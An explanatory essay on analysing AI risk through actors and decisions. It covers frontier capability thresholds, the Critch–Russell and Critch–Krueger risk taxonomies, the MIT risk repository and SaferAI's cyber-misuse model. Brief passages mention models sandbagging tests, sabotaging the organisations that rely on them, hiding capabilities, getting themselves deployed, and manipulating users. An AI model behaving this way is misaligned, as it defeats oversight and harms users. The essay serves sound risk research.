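# Analysing AI risk through actors and their decisions

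## What actor-centred analysis is and what it is set against

AI risk analysis is the attempt to work out what harm artificial intelligence might do, how likely that harm is, and what would prevent it. Much of it is technology-centred. Its basic units are the properties of AI systems, above all their capabilities, and the analyst asks what a system can do and when that becomes dangerous enough to call for safeguards. Actor-centred analysis starts from actors and their decisions. An actor is a person, group, company or state that can choose among courses of action; on some accounts an AI system can be one too. A decision is a choice the actor could have made differently, such as whether to train a model, release it, sell access to it, attack someone with it or prohibit it.

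Suppose a model can coach a beginner through making a nerve agent. An analyst who starts with the technology asks how good the coaching is and whether the beginner could have got as far with a textbook and a search engine. An analyst who starts with the actors asks who wants a nerve agent, how many such people there are, why the company released the model, and whether a competitor would have released something similar a month later. Most serious work on AI risk does some of both, but the approaches differ in which questions analysts study carefully and which they answer with a quick assumption.

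### What technology-centred analysis does well

Its great advantage is that people can test a capability repeatedly. A developer, meaning a company or other body that trains AI models, can give this year's model and last year's the same tasks and see which does better. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers do this. The quickest method is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), it is probably safe enough too. When comparison doesn't settle the matter, testers look for bottlenecks. If experts think laboratory skill is what stops novices from making a biological weapon, testers check whether the model can get novices through laboratory protocols. The most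 direct tests simulate large parts of an attack from end to end. Novices attempt the core steps with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

Such tests can go wrong in many ways. The training data may have contained the answers, or the model may have refused a question it could have answered, or deliberately underperformed. But testers know about these problems and can check for them.

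Test results matter more because developers have tied rules to them. A capability threshold is a level of capability that is meant to trigger safeguards once a model reaches it, and an if-then commitment is a promise to apply those safeguards when that happens. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer commits to strengthening security, controlling deployment and monitoring use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an early statement of the idea, calls such a capability a tripwire. The approach is attractive because it applies costly precautions only to models that pose the danger. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks for their most capable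 models, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), though many of the measures in them are voluntary.

OpenAI's handling of a model named Astra shows a rule of this kind in operation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. On 7 August 2026 the company announced, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule this out for Astra. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the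 first of its models to do so, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records. Two days later it released the model with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. The thresholds themselves may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)

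In early August OpenAI acted because it could no longer show that Astra was under the line, although nobody had shown that it was over. Anthropic (2026), another developer, had the same problem with biology and described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it cannot argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Better tests might solve these measurement problems. Actor-centred analysis is based on a further objection, that even a perfect measurement of capability would leave part of the risk unmeasured.

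### Torres's two worlds

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) makes the complaint in its simplest form. It covers existential catastrophe in general, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe decline in the quality of life, and treats AI as one case among several. By a tool, Torres means a technology that someone or something could use in pursuit of a goal. An agent is anything that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of. This is roughly what "actor" means. Torres argues that a tool can cause a catastrophe only in combination with an agent, since someone has to engineer the pandemic or launch the missile.

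Torres then imagines two worlds. World X has many technologies that could each wipe out a species, but its inhabitants are compassionate and almost never turn to violence. World Y has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warlike. An observer who considers the inhabitants as well as the technologies will conclude that Y is more likely to destroy itself, while counting technologies alone would make X seem far more dangerous.

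The thought experiment works as a counterexample to the view that the dangerous technologies in a world determine how dangerous that world is, and it is hard to see how anyone who holds that view could answer it. However, few people hold the view in so strong a form, and worlds X and Y prove little beyond its falsehood. They do not show that agents matter more than tools, or even as much. Taking away the one weapon in Y would close that route to catastrophe even if the inhabitants stayed as warlike as before. Torres's request that scholars give agents "equal consideration" rests on a separate argument, that the subject has been neglected. The thought experiment also stipulates how peaceable the inhabitants are. In the actual world someone would have to find this out, and no benchmark exists for it.

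Then there are accidents. Torres grants that error may be the likeliest route to catastrophe in X, and a few months later Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, attached numbers to the worry. Imagine ten billion people, of whom 500 have a button that would destroy everything, and give each of the 500 a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. If the accidents are independent of one another, the chance that nobody slips in a decade is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.7 per cent. Catastrophe is more than 99 per cent likely. In general, with *n* people who have access and a probability *p* that each of them sets the thing off, the probability of catastrophe is

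1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Kindness can bring the deliberate part of *p* close to zero without changing the accidental part. Torres sees no apparent connection between moral character and avoiding errors. To hold the danger to 1 per cent per decade, *p* would have to fall to about one in 50,000 with 500 buttons, or one in 500 with five. So the peaceable world is safe only if its inhabitants are also extremely careful, or if somebody limits the number of buttons or makes them harder to press. The last two remedies concern the technology and access to it, but somebody still has to decide on them.

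Torres also raises the argument that tools should be studied first because people have changed little in 30,000 years, while the technologies available to them have changed enormously. Torres replies only that studying the human side can suggest new ways to reduce the risk. A stronger reply seems to be that human nature may be stable, but who holds a technology, and what companies and governments choose to do with it, can change within months.

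### Capability, propensity, hazard and risk

Applying this analysis to AI requires distinguishing four terms, starting with capability and propensity. A capability is what an AI system can do if someone, or the system itself, tries to make it do so. A propensity is what the system tends to do when it has a choice. A locksmith, for example, may have the capability to open every door in the street without the propensity to do so. The distinction matters because each requires different evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers the possibility that AI systems might sabotage the organisations that rely on them. A developer could respond with tests showing that its models are unable to carry out irreversible sabotage, which would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. It could also offer evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive or manipulate their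 users, though a model might meet either standard without meeting the other.

The terms hazard and risk come from the study of disasters. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) defines a hazard as a source of potential harm, and risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In its volcano example, a huge but very unlikely eruption may carry less risk than a moderate one that is much more probable. Risk also depends on exposure, which is who or what the eruption could reach, and vulnerability, which is how badly it would harm them. There is no risk unless hazard, exposure and vulnerability are all present, so a volcano that can reach nobody and nothing of value is a hazard but poses no risk.

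*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, makes the same separation for AI. It describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Risk arises from the combination of what models can do, how threat actors (people who would use an AI system to cause harm on purpose) behave, and how vulnerable real systems are. In the report's terms, the hazard is a latent capability, the harm is actual economic or physical damage, and a chain of events has to connect the two. A capability test shows whether the first link exists, but not how likely or how large the damage would be. An analyst who ignores the rest of the chain may overestimate the risk as easily as underestimate it. Several co-authors build the kind of risk models the report recommends, so their view of how badly the field needs such models calls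 for some caution, but the distinction holds up whether or not that view is right.

The volcano comparison leaves out the human decisions that actor-centred analysis examines. Geological processes determine when a volcano erupts, but the probability of harm from AI misuse depends on what a person or group decides, and they may decide differently when the defences change or an easier method becomes available. OpenAI, for example, describes Astra's capability as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". Somebody has to provide those tools and that access, and the risk depends on who gets them, what they want, and how quickly the owners of the flawed systems make repairs.

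### A difference of degree

Technology-centred analysis has always taken some account of people. The capability tests are based on threat modelling, in which developers and outside experts work out who might attack and how, and the simulated attacks need novices to carry them out. OpenAI's test for deciding which dangers to track also refers to actors. The harm must be one that "that threat actor" could not have achieved, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools of 2021. The thresholds are the clearest evidence, and the table sets out some that OpenAI published in April 2025 and Anthropic published in April 2026.

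| Threshold | Who acts | What the AI system adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Enables the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis by itself |
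| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | Nobody in particular | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
| Anthropic: known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining the weapon and deploying it |
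| Anthropic: new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significant help towards catastrophes far worse than COVID-19 |
| Anthropic: sabotage | The AI system itself, in an organisation that relies on it heavily | Enough autonomy and subterfuge to make a later global catastrophe substantially likelier |

Anthropic has since revised the threshold for new kinds of weapon in a version dated 26 May 2026, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

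The biological thresholds can hardly avoid specifying a person, because "can help make a weapon" is meaningless without knowing whom the model is helping. A professor of virology starts with far more knowledge than a first-year student. The High cybersecurity threshold specifies the target's defences but not the attacker. The sabotage threshold depends partly on how heavily an organisation has chosen to rely on the model, which no test of the model could reveal. Anthropic's column heading, "capability or usage threshold", is therefore fair.

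These frameworks remain centred on technology because they hold the actor fixed. They assume a novice with a degree but don't specify the novice's motive or alternatives, and the threshold doesn't depend on how many such novices there are. This is sensible for measuring models because it keeps the results comparable. But OpenAI links its High biological threshold to an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state actors. Getting from "a novice could" to "attacks will become more frequent" requires an assumption about how many novices would want to try. Actor-centred analysis concentrates on that assumption. It also needs the capability tests, since a count of would-be attackers is of little use unless we know what the model would do for them.

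Developers have also moved along this scale. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that explain how capabilities, specific threats and existing safeguards fit together. It has also separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, reasoning that the overall danger depends on what several developers do.

### Two claims that do not follow

Actor-centred analysis allows for dangerous machines as well as dangerous people. Torres's definition of an agent deliberately leaves open what an agent is made of, and Torres counts a superintelligent machine among the agents that might cause a catastrophe. Torres objects when scholars consider such machines but forget the humans who could do the same. An analyst can use the approach whether or not they think today's AI systems choose in the required sense.

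An actor-centred account of an accident identifies the choices that led to it, but it need not blame anyone for them. The other misreading is that someone must always be to blame. In the example of the 500 people with buttons, each person has a 99 per cent chance of getting through the decade without a slip, which is hardly reckless. Somebody decided to hand out 500 buttons, perhaps for a decent reason, or perhaps because a rival was handing out more and every available choice looked bad. Handing out five would have cut the danger from over 99 per cent to about 5 per cent. An analyst can establish that and recommend five without settling whether anyone did wrong. To judge that, the analyst would need to know what the person understood at the time and what else they could have done.

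## Sorting risks by who acted and what they intended

An analyst who traces harms back to decisions needs a way to sort those decisions, because they may have little in common. A terrorist's decision to build a bomb and a trading firm's decision to buy faster software can both damage a whole society. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts such cases by accountability, meaning whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a single group, and whether they acted deliberately.

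### Five questions, six types

The method comes from safety engineering. In a fault tree analysis, an engineer writes the accident at the top of a page and divides the ways it could happen by asking a question at each branch, such as whether a valve worked. If the possible answers to each question cover all cases, any such accident must fall under one of the branches. Critch and Russell write "harm at a societal scale" at the top and divide the cases with five questions about the people who created the AI technology.

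| Question about the creators | Answer that ends the sorting | Type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected |
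| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | No | 4. Willful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | No | 5. Criminal weaponization |
| The same question | Yes | 6. State weaponization |

As an example of "bigger than expected", Critch and Russell imagine a company that generates artificial hate speech to train its detection software. The collection leaks, and people who want to stir up hatred start using it. In "worse than expected", the creators wanted a large effect, but it turned out to be harmful, as with a popular product that causes problems and then partly solves them, but only for its own users. In willful indifference, as in industrial pollution, the creators foresaw a harmful side effect and put up with it.

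The tree covers every case because each question has two possible answers, and each answer leads to another question or a category. The first question is essential to this because asking what "the creators" expected makes sense only if they are a group that can have an expectation. Critch and Russell criticise an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for assuming that they are. Cases with no such group go into "diffusion of responsibility", including Critch and Russell's story of a "production web" of automated companies.

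Critch and Russell also warn that an exhaustive taxonomy isn't necessarily useful. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would be just as exhaustive, but uninformative. They think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. The tree does fairly well at pointing to interventions, because its types of risk call for different remedies. If no company is accountable, some institution has to monitor how everyone's systems interact. Unexpectedly large effects call for professional standards and for AI systems that limit their own impact. A well-meaning company whose product does harm should measure whether users benefit as well as how much they use it, while an indifferent company needs outside auditors and rules it can't ignore. Critch and Russell suggest making software hard for criminals to take apart and modify.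 They also hope AI might help states negotiate peace, but admit that this is a long shot.

### Three cases

The first question is enough to classify the 2010 "flash crash" as diffusion of responsibility, because no unified group had created the technology. Stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and, by Critch and Russell's account, took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash. The charge doesn't change the classification, because the question is who created the technology, and Sarao had not created the other firms' algorithms. Technology-centred analysis would struggle with this case, because someone testing any one of the algorithms alone would probably have found nothing alarming.

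Whether harm from a military system counts as weaponization depends partly on whether anyone meant the system to hurt people. Suppose a defence ministry pays a contractor to build a swarm of armed drones that kills thousands of civilians. This is state weaponization because the contractor was acting for a government, everyone involved expected a major impact and a serious risk, and the drones were meant to harm someone, even if only enemy soldiers. Now suppose the ministry had instead built a system to detect incoming missiles, and a false alarm started a war. Nobody meant the detector to hurt anyone, so this would be "worse than expected" if the ministry thought the detector was reliable, and willful indifference if it knew about the false alarms and switched the detector on anyway.

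The hardest of the three cases to classify is a recommender system, the software that chooses what an app's user sees next. In this case, the system learns to keep people watching by making them anxious. One company built it, expected it to have a large effect, and intended no harm. How the risk is classified then depends on whether the company expected a substantial risk of harm.

Critch and Russell tell two invented stories that show how small the difference can be between failing to notice a harm and carrying on despite objections. In one, an email assistant learns from positive feedback whenever a user sends the message it suggested. It gets more feedback when it makes users nervous about offending people, so it gradually makes them secretive and touchy. Its creators take years to notice, and wish they had asked users how they were feeling. In the other, a company's automated testing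 finds that the company can win customers by getting users to create problems for each other that only its tools can solve. Some employees object, but an outside audit is inconclusive because nobody can make sense of the testing system, and the company carries on.

These companies could look identical from outside, with the same growth and the same unhappy users. To tell them apart, an analyst needs evidence of what people inside believed and when, such as internal research, emails, complaints and testimony. Even that may not settle the question, because people in the same company can have different expectations. In the second story, some employees were worried while their managers kept putting off changing a profitable strategy, and the tree has no rule for deciding whose expectation counts as the company's. The classification can also change over time, as when a product that was worse than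 expected at launch becomes a case of willful indifference once the managers learn of the problems and decide to do nothing.

This gives companies a reason not to study their users, since a company that never does so can always say it was surprised. Courts often deal with this by considering what a company should have known as well as what it did know. Critch and Russell do not include a question about what a company should have known.

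The questions also omit precautions, which matters for the companies that build the most capable models. OpenAI expects its models to change society, and it published capability thresholds because it expects some of them to be dangerous. It doesn't intend harm, but the questions, taken literally, would put it under willful indifference unless it believes its safeguards have made the remaining risk insubstantial. That seems unfair to a developer that spends heavily on safeguards, and it puts that developer in the same category as one that spends nothing.

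Misuse by outsiders is hard to classify as well. In one of Critch and Russell's examples of criminal weaponization, someone adapts a delivery drone's algorithm so that the drone carries explosives, but the people who wrote the algorithm meant no harm. The example fits the category only if the person who adapted the algorithm counts as its creator. This is reasonable for someone who rewrote drone software, but much less so for someone who typed questions into a chatbot.

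### What the development team recognised and permitted

An earlier tree handles some of these cases better. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) considers only human extinction. The event at the top of its tree is the deployment of a "prepotent" AI technology, meaning one whose effects would be transformative and unstoppable, that humanity would not survive because the technology is misaligned. The paper is for AI developers, so the tree's questions are about the development team.

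Critch and Krueger first ask whether a single team was primarily responsible. If not, they class the case as uncoordinated development. In their example, one group deploys a powerful system that lacks a key ability, another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and the system finds and uses the algorithm. If a single team was responsible, they ask whether it failed to recognise that the technology was or would become prepotent, then whether it failed to recognise the misalignment, and finally whether deployment happened without the team's permission. If the answer to all three is no, the case is voluntary deployment, in which the team recognised both problems and allowed deployment anyway. They suggest that a team might do this out of indifference, out of malice, or because somebody, possibly an AI system, had persuaded it to accept a confused moral argument.

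The question about permission is the most useful difference. It covers accidental releases, theft by hackers or soldiers, and a system that finds a way to get itself deployed. It also covers a technology that was safe when the team released it but became dangerous through later events the team didn't intend. Critch and Russell's tree has no branch for a stolen model. But Critch and Krueger put indifference and malice in the same type. A regulator would want to separate them, since a large fine might change the behaviour of an indifferent company but is unlikely to stop a terrorist.

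Both trees depend on evidence about beliefs. Critch and Krueger add that a system's behaviour might hide what it can do. A team could then test carefully and still fail to recognise the danger. This would be the same type of failure as if the team had never run any tests.

### Fanatics and manufacturers

Neither tree goes into much detail about people who want to cause a catastrophe. Critch and Russell tell no stories about criminals because they consider such harm easy to imagine. Torres's 2016 papers on agential risk cover these people much more closely, describing several types of agent that might destroy the world on purpose if they had the means. Apocalyptic terrorists believe that this world has to end before a better one can begin. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Misguided moral actors reach a similar conclusion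 through ethics. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters, for instance, might decide that painless extinction would be a kindness. Ecoterrorists want to save nature from humanity. Idiosyncratic actors have private motives, like those of some school shooters, and would kill everyone if they could. Torres also lists superintelligent machines.

Motives matter partly because they affect which weapons someone would want. An ecoterrorist, for example, has good reason to prefer a disease that infects only humans to a nuclear war. Motives also keep most political terrorists off the list, however violent they are, because someone fighting for a homeland needs it to be there afterwards.

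Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in "Agents of Doom", a 2021 article for BBC Future, for concentrating on the powerful producers of hazards rather than on fanatics. These producers, such as the governments that build nuclear arsenals, the fossil fuel industry and the large technology companies, don't want the world to end. In the 2023 tree, most of them would come under willful indifference, state weaponization or diffusion of responsibility, while most of Torres's human types would come under criminal weaponization.

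Kemp seems to be right about nuclear weapons and climate change. No doomsday sect has a nuclear arsenal, and the climate can warm without anyone intending it. The argument is weaker for hazards that are easy to copy. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it has little control over who uses the model, and the users' motives start to matter a good deal. In 2023 Torres proposed combining the two approaches. This seems sensible, because producers decide what there is to misuse, and their decisions are dangerous partly because some people would misuse what they make. Producers are also much easier to regulate because they are few and easy to find, whereas a lone fanatic may be unknown until the attack.

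### Counting who gets the blame

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts how often existing work attributes AI risks to people and how often to machines. The group, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extracted 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks and taxonomies of AI risk. They coded the entries by entity (who or what causes the risk), intent and timing. About 1,480 entries contained enough information to code.

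| Coded by | Shares of coded entries |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI system 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

"Other" covers entries that were unclear, and for entity it also covers risks that arise from people and AI systems interacting.

These are shares of written descriptions of risk, so a danger that appears in twenty frameworks can count twenty times. A single reviewer coded each entry, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would code the entries in the same way. The gap between 42 and 38 per cent therefore means very little. Much of it may reflect how the entries were worded. "AI systems discriminate against job applicants" and "companies screen applicants with biased AI systems" could describe the same event, but the first sounds like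 a risk from AI and the second like a risk from humans. Slattery and colleagues reasonably coded entries as their sources presented them, so the sources' phrasing affects the totals. They suggest that regulators could address the human share through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards, but the choice of remedy would then depend on how each risk was phrased. They also point out that many "AI risks" need people to intervene during design, development or governance.

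The coding also merges some cases that the 2023 tree separates. Slattery and colleagues developed their scheme from Yampolskiy's, which Critch and Russell criticised for assuming a unified intention. The flash crash, which involved many companies, and the email assistant, which involved only one, would probably both be coded as caused by AI, unintentional and after deployment. The scheme also counts a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a company that foresaw the damage to its users and carried on would be in the same category as a terrorist.

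The same group applies this coding to real events, using reports from the public AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Repository classes about half of reported incidents as intentional and only 2 per cent as happening before deployment. Its timeline shows that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans instead of AI systems. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents, and deepfakes usually make it obvious that a person acted on purpose. A recommender system that slowly makes its users miserable is much less likely to be reported. The rising shares are therefore not good evidence that people are behaving worse or AI systems better.

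Language models do this coding because there are too many reports for people to read. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of how well they do it. Two human reviewers coded ten incidents separately and then settled their differences. On entity, intent and timing, all eight models matched the agreed answers more closely than the reviewers had originally matched each other. Ten incidents is a very small sample. The reviewers also had to rely on the same written reports as the models, so the test measures how consistently readers interpret a report. If a journalist was wrong about what a company knew, the reviewers and models could all agree on the same wrong answer.

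### Whom the experts hold responsible

Finding out who caused a harm doesn't settle who should have prevented it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about prevention. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. It covered 24 risks from the MIT repository. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

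For each risk they rated seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible":

- developers of general-purpose AI
- developers of specialised AI for particular uses or industries
- deployers, who put AI systems into products, services or their own operations
- infrastructure providers, who supply computing power, cloud services or data
- governance actors, meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies
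- users
- affected stakeholders, such as a job applicant whom an AI system has screened out

General-purpose developers had a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all of the 24 risks, and agreement was especially common for safety failures in AI systems and for malicious use. Governance actors scored 4 or 5 on most risks. Affected stakeholders mostly scored 2 or 3, and infrastructure providers scored comparatively low. The experts also rated each actor's vulnerability, and the order was very different. Users and affected stakeholders scored 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, while developers typically scored 3 or 4.

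Saeri and colleagues point out that such a gap is normal. Passengers are the people most at risk from an unsafe aircraft, and nobody expects them to inspect the engines. In aviation, however, binding standards and liability give manufacturers strong reasons to care about passengers. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Repository's summary of the study, describes the equivalents for AI as "nascent or absent".

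Some experts disagreed with the majority. On discrimination, one argued that users should bear more responsibility than general-purpose developers, comparing developers to knife makers, who are not to blame for stabbings. If manufacturers had to answer for knife crime, this expert said, they would make blunt knives and criminals would switch to clubs. Another thought cloud companies deserved a high rating because they decide which models and bias checks their customers can get and at what price. More data would not resolve these disputes because, as Saeri and colleagues say, disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values, unlike disagreement about vulnerability, which is mostly about facts.

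The ratings are hard to turn into a division of labour, because the study's definition of responsibility combined an obligation to act, the ability to act and a causal contribution to the harm, and experts gave one score for all three. A government might score 5 on cyberattacks because it ought to act, even if it has few people who know how. The list of actors also has no separate category for attackers, so a gang that uses a chatbot to write malicious software would presumably count as a user, like an office worker who uses it to write letters. That is defensible in a study of who should address a risk, since criminals can't be expected to help, but the high scores for developers therefore don't show that experts think developers cause more harm than criminals do.

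The panel assigned most of the responsibility to frontier AI companies and governments, but few of its members worked for either. Among the experts whose employer is on record, 4 per cent worked for frontier AI companies and 5 per cent for governments, compared with 45 per cent at universities and 24 per cent at other research organisations. The result is therefore mainly a judgement by researchers about other people's duties. The experts may well be right, and people from those companies would have had an obvious interest in disagreeing.

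The experts in the study gave "competitive dynamics", meaning developers or states racing each other and cutting corners, an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as "dangerous capabilities". The equal scores support looking beyond capabilities, because no test of a model would detect a race between companies.

### One event, several actors

Sorting works best when one actor's decision stands out, but in many harms none does. Suppose a developer rushes out a model to keep up with a rival and neglects security. Criminals steal the model and use it to shut down hospitals across a country. A regulator had known about the poor security for a year. An analyst who starts with the developer would call this "worse than expected" or "willful indifference", while one who starts with the thieves would call it "criminal weaponization". Under Critch and Krueger's questions, if extended to harms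 short of extinction, it would be an "involuntary deployment". In the MIT coding it would probably be human, intentional and after deployment. Each classification is reasonable, but all of them leave out the regulator and the rival.

A list of capabilities would record this case as a single entry, a model that can break into computer networks. Examining each actor reveals at least four points where someone could have acted differently: the developer's security, the timing of the release, the regulator's silence and the theft. This detail is useful to anyone trying to prevent the next attack, but it is lost if the analyst then assigns the case a single type. Statistics built from single labels will tend to leave out whoever acted earlier in the chain.

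Critch and Krueger deal with part of this problem by adding a second tier of risks, social conditions that make the direct routes to catastrophe more likely. One is a race between developers, which they argue raises the risk of every type in their tree. They don't claim that the second tier is complete, and it is hard to see how it could be, because there is no obvious place to stop listing the causes of causes.

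Sorting also doesn't show how likely a risk is. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository doesn't capture the likelihood or severity of risks, or how they interact. The same is true of the trees, whose branches would be identical whether there were three would-be attackers or three million.

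## Putting the number and behaviour of attackers into a risk estimate

An analyst who wants to distinguish three would-be attackers from three million has to put their number into the estimate. SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, published a way of doing this for cyberattacks in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply four factors:

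expected yearly harm = number of threat actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $20 million of harm a year. If AI raises the success rate by half, to 3 per cent, the harm rises to $30 million. If AI raises all four factors by half, the harm rises to about $101 million, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is a little over 5. An analyst who measured only the change in success rate would have predicted $10 million of that $81 million increase.

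Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, volume or reach from using AI. Murray and colleagues measure efficacy uplift by dividing the probability of success with AI by the probability without it. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attempts, which is the number of actors multiplied by the attempts per actor. When all four factors in the example rise by half, efficacy uplift is 1.5 and volume uplift is 2.25. They also look for target uplift, where attackers move on to larger and better-defended victims, but have no simple formula for it. Developers' trials comparing novices with and without a model measure only efficacy uplift.

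Multiplying frequencies, probabilities and losses is an old idea. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers break an accident into events and give each a probability. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of this method to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors. They also describe an established cybersecurity method that includes how often attackers strike. SaferAI adds a link between each factor and what an AI system can do.

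### From scenarios to a simulation

The first of the method's six steps is choosing scenarios, since nobody could model every possible attack. Murray and colleagues define a scenario by its actor, its target and its vector (the route the attack takes). They describe actors using a five-level scale of operational capacity that Sella Nevo and colleagues published in 2024. The scale classifies operations, so an "OC3 actor" is one whose most ambitious operations are at level OC3.

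| Level | Typical attacker | Scenarios modelled |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs and hobbyists | Phishing, meaning deceptive messages, to defraud businesses |
| OC2 | Individual professionals looking for easy opportunities | Data theft using bought passwords; stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates | Overloading a company's systems with traffic; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large ones |
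| OC4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations on routine work | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites; sabotage of large ones |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | Espionage |

In the second step, they model each scenario using the four factors. To estimate the probability of success, they divide the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods with 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. They keep only the tactics whose failure would ruin the attack, and multiply the probabilities because the attacker has to succeed at all of them. If an attack had five stages and each worked half the time, one attempt in 32 would succeed. An AI system that made one stage certain to work would double that to one in 16.

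The third step is to estimate all these numbers for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This baseline draws on reports from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from the years before AI became common among attackers. One expert reviewed each baseline. The data are poor, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet about their losses. Murray and colleagues also count all harm in dollars for simplicity, although sabotage of infrastructure could kill people.

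The fourth and fifth steps use benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues chose two benchmarks as indicators of what AI can do. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. In BountyBench, an AI system has to find, exploit or repair 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts then estimate each factor, assuming that an AI system can solve a particular task and all the easier ones. For every estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. They discuss one another's reasoning and then estimate again.

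This works better for some factors than for others. A solved puzzle is some evidence about whether a break-in will succeed, but much weaker evidence about how many people will take up extortion. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is most of what a phishing attack involves. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data link a benchmark score to any of the factors, which is why they ask experts.

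The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a spread of possible totals. All the values in one draw come from the same expert, which matters when experts who expect many attackers also expect expensive attacks. Suppose one expert expects 100 successful attacks costing $1 million each, and another expects 300 costing $3 million each. Their totals are $100 million and $900 million, which average $500 million. Averaging the numbers of attacks and the costs separately would give 200 attacks at $2 million each, for a total of only $400 million.

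With the whole chain in place, a developer could make a claim about harm instead of saying only that a model has a dangerous capability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark score that would imply, with 90 per cent confidence, expected damage above $1 billion a year. A regulator could compare that figure with a limit, as aviation authorities do when they require catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

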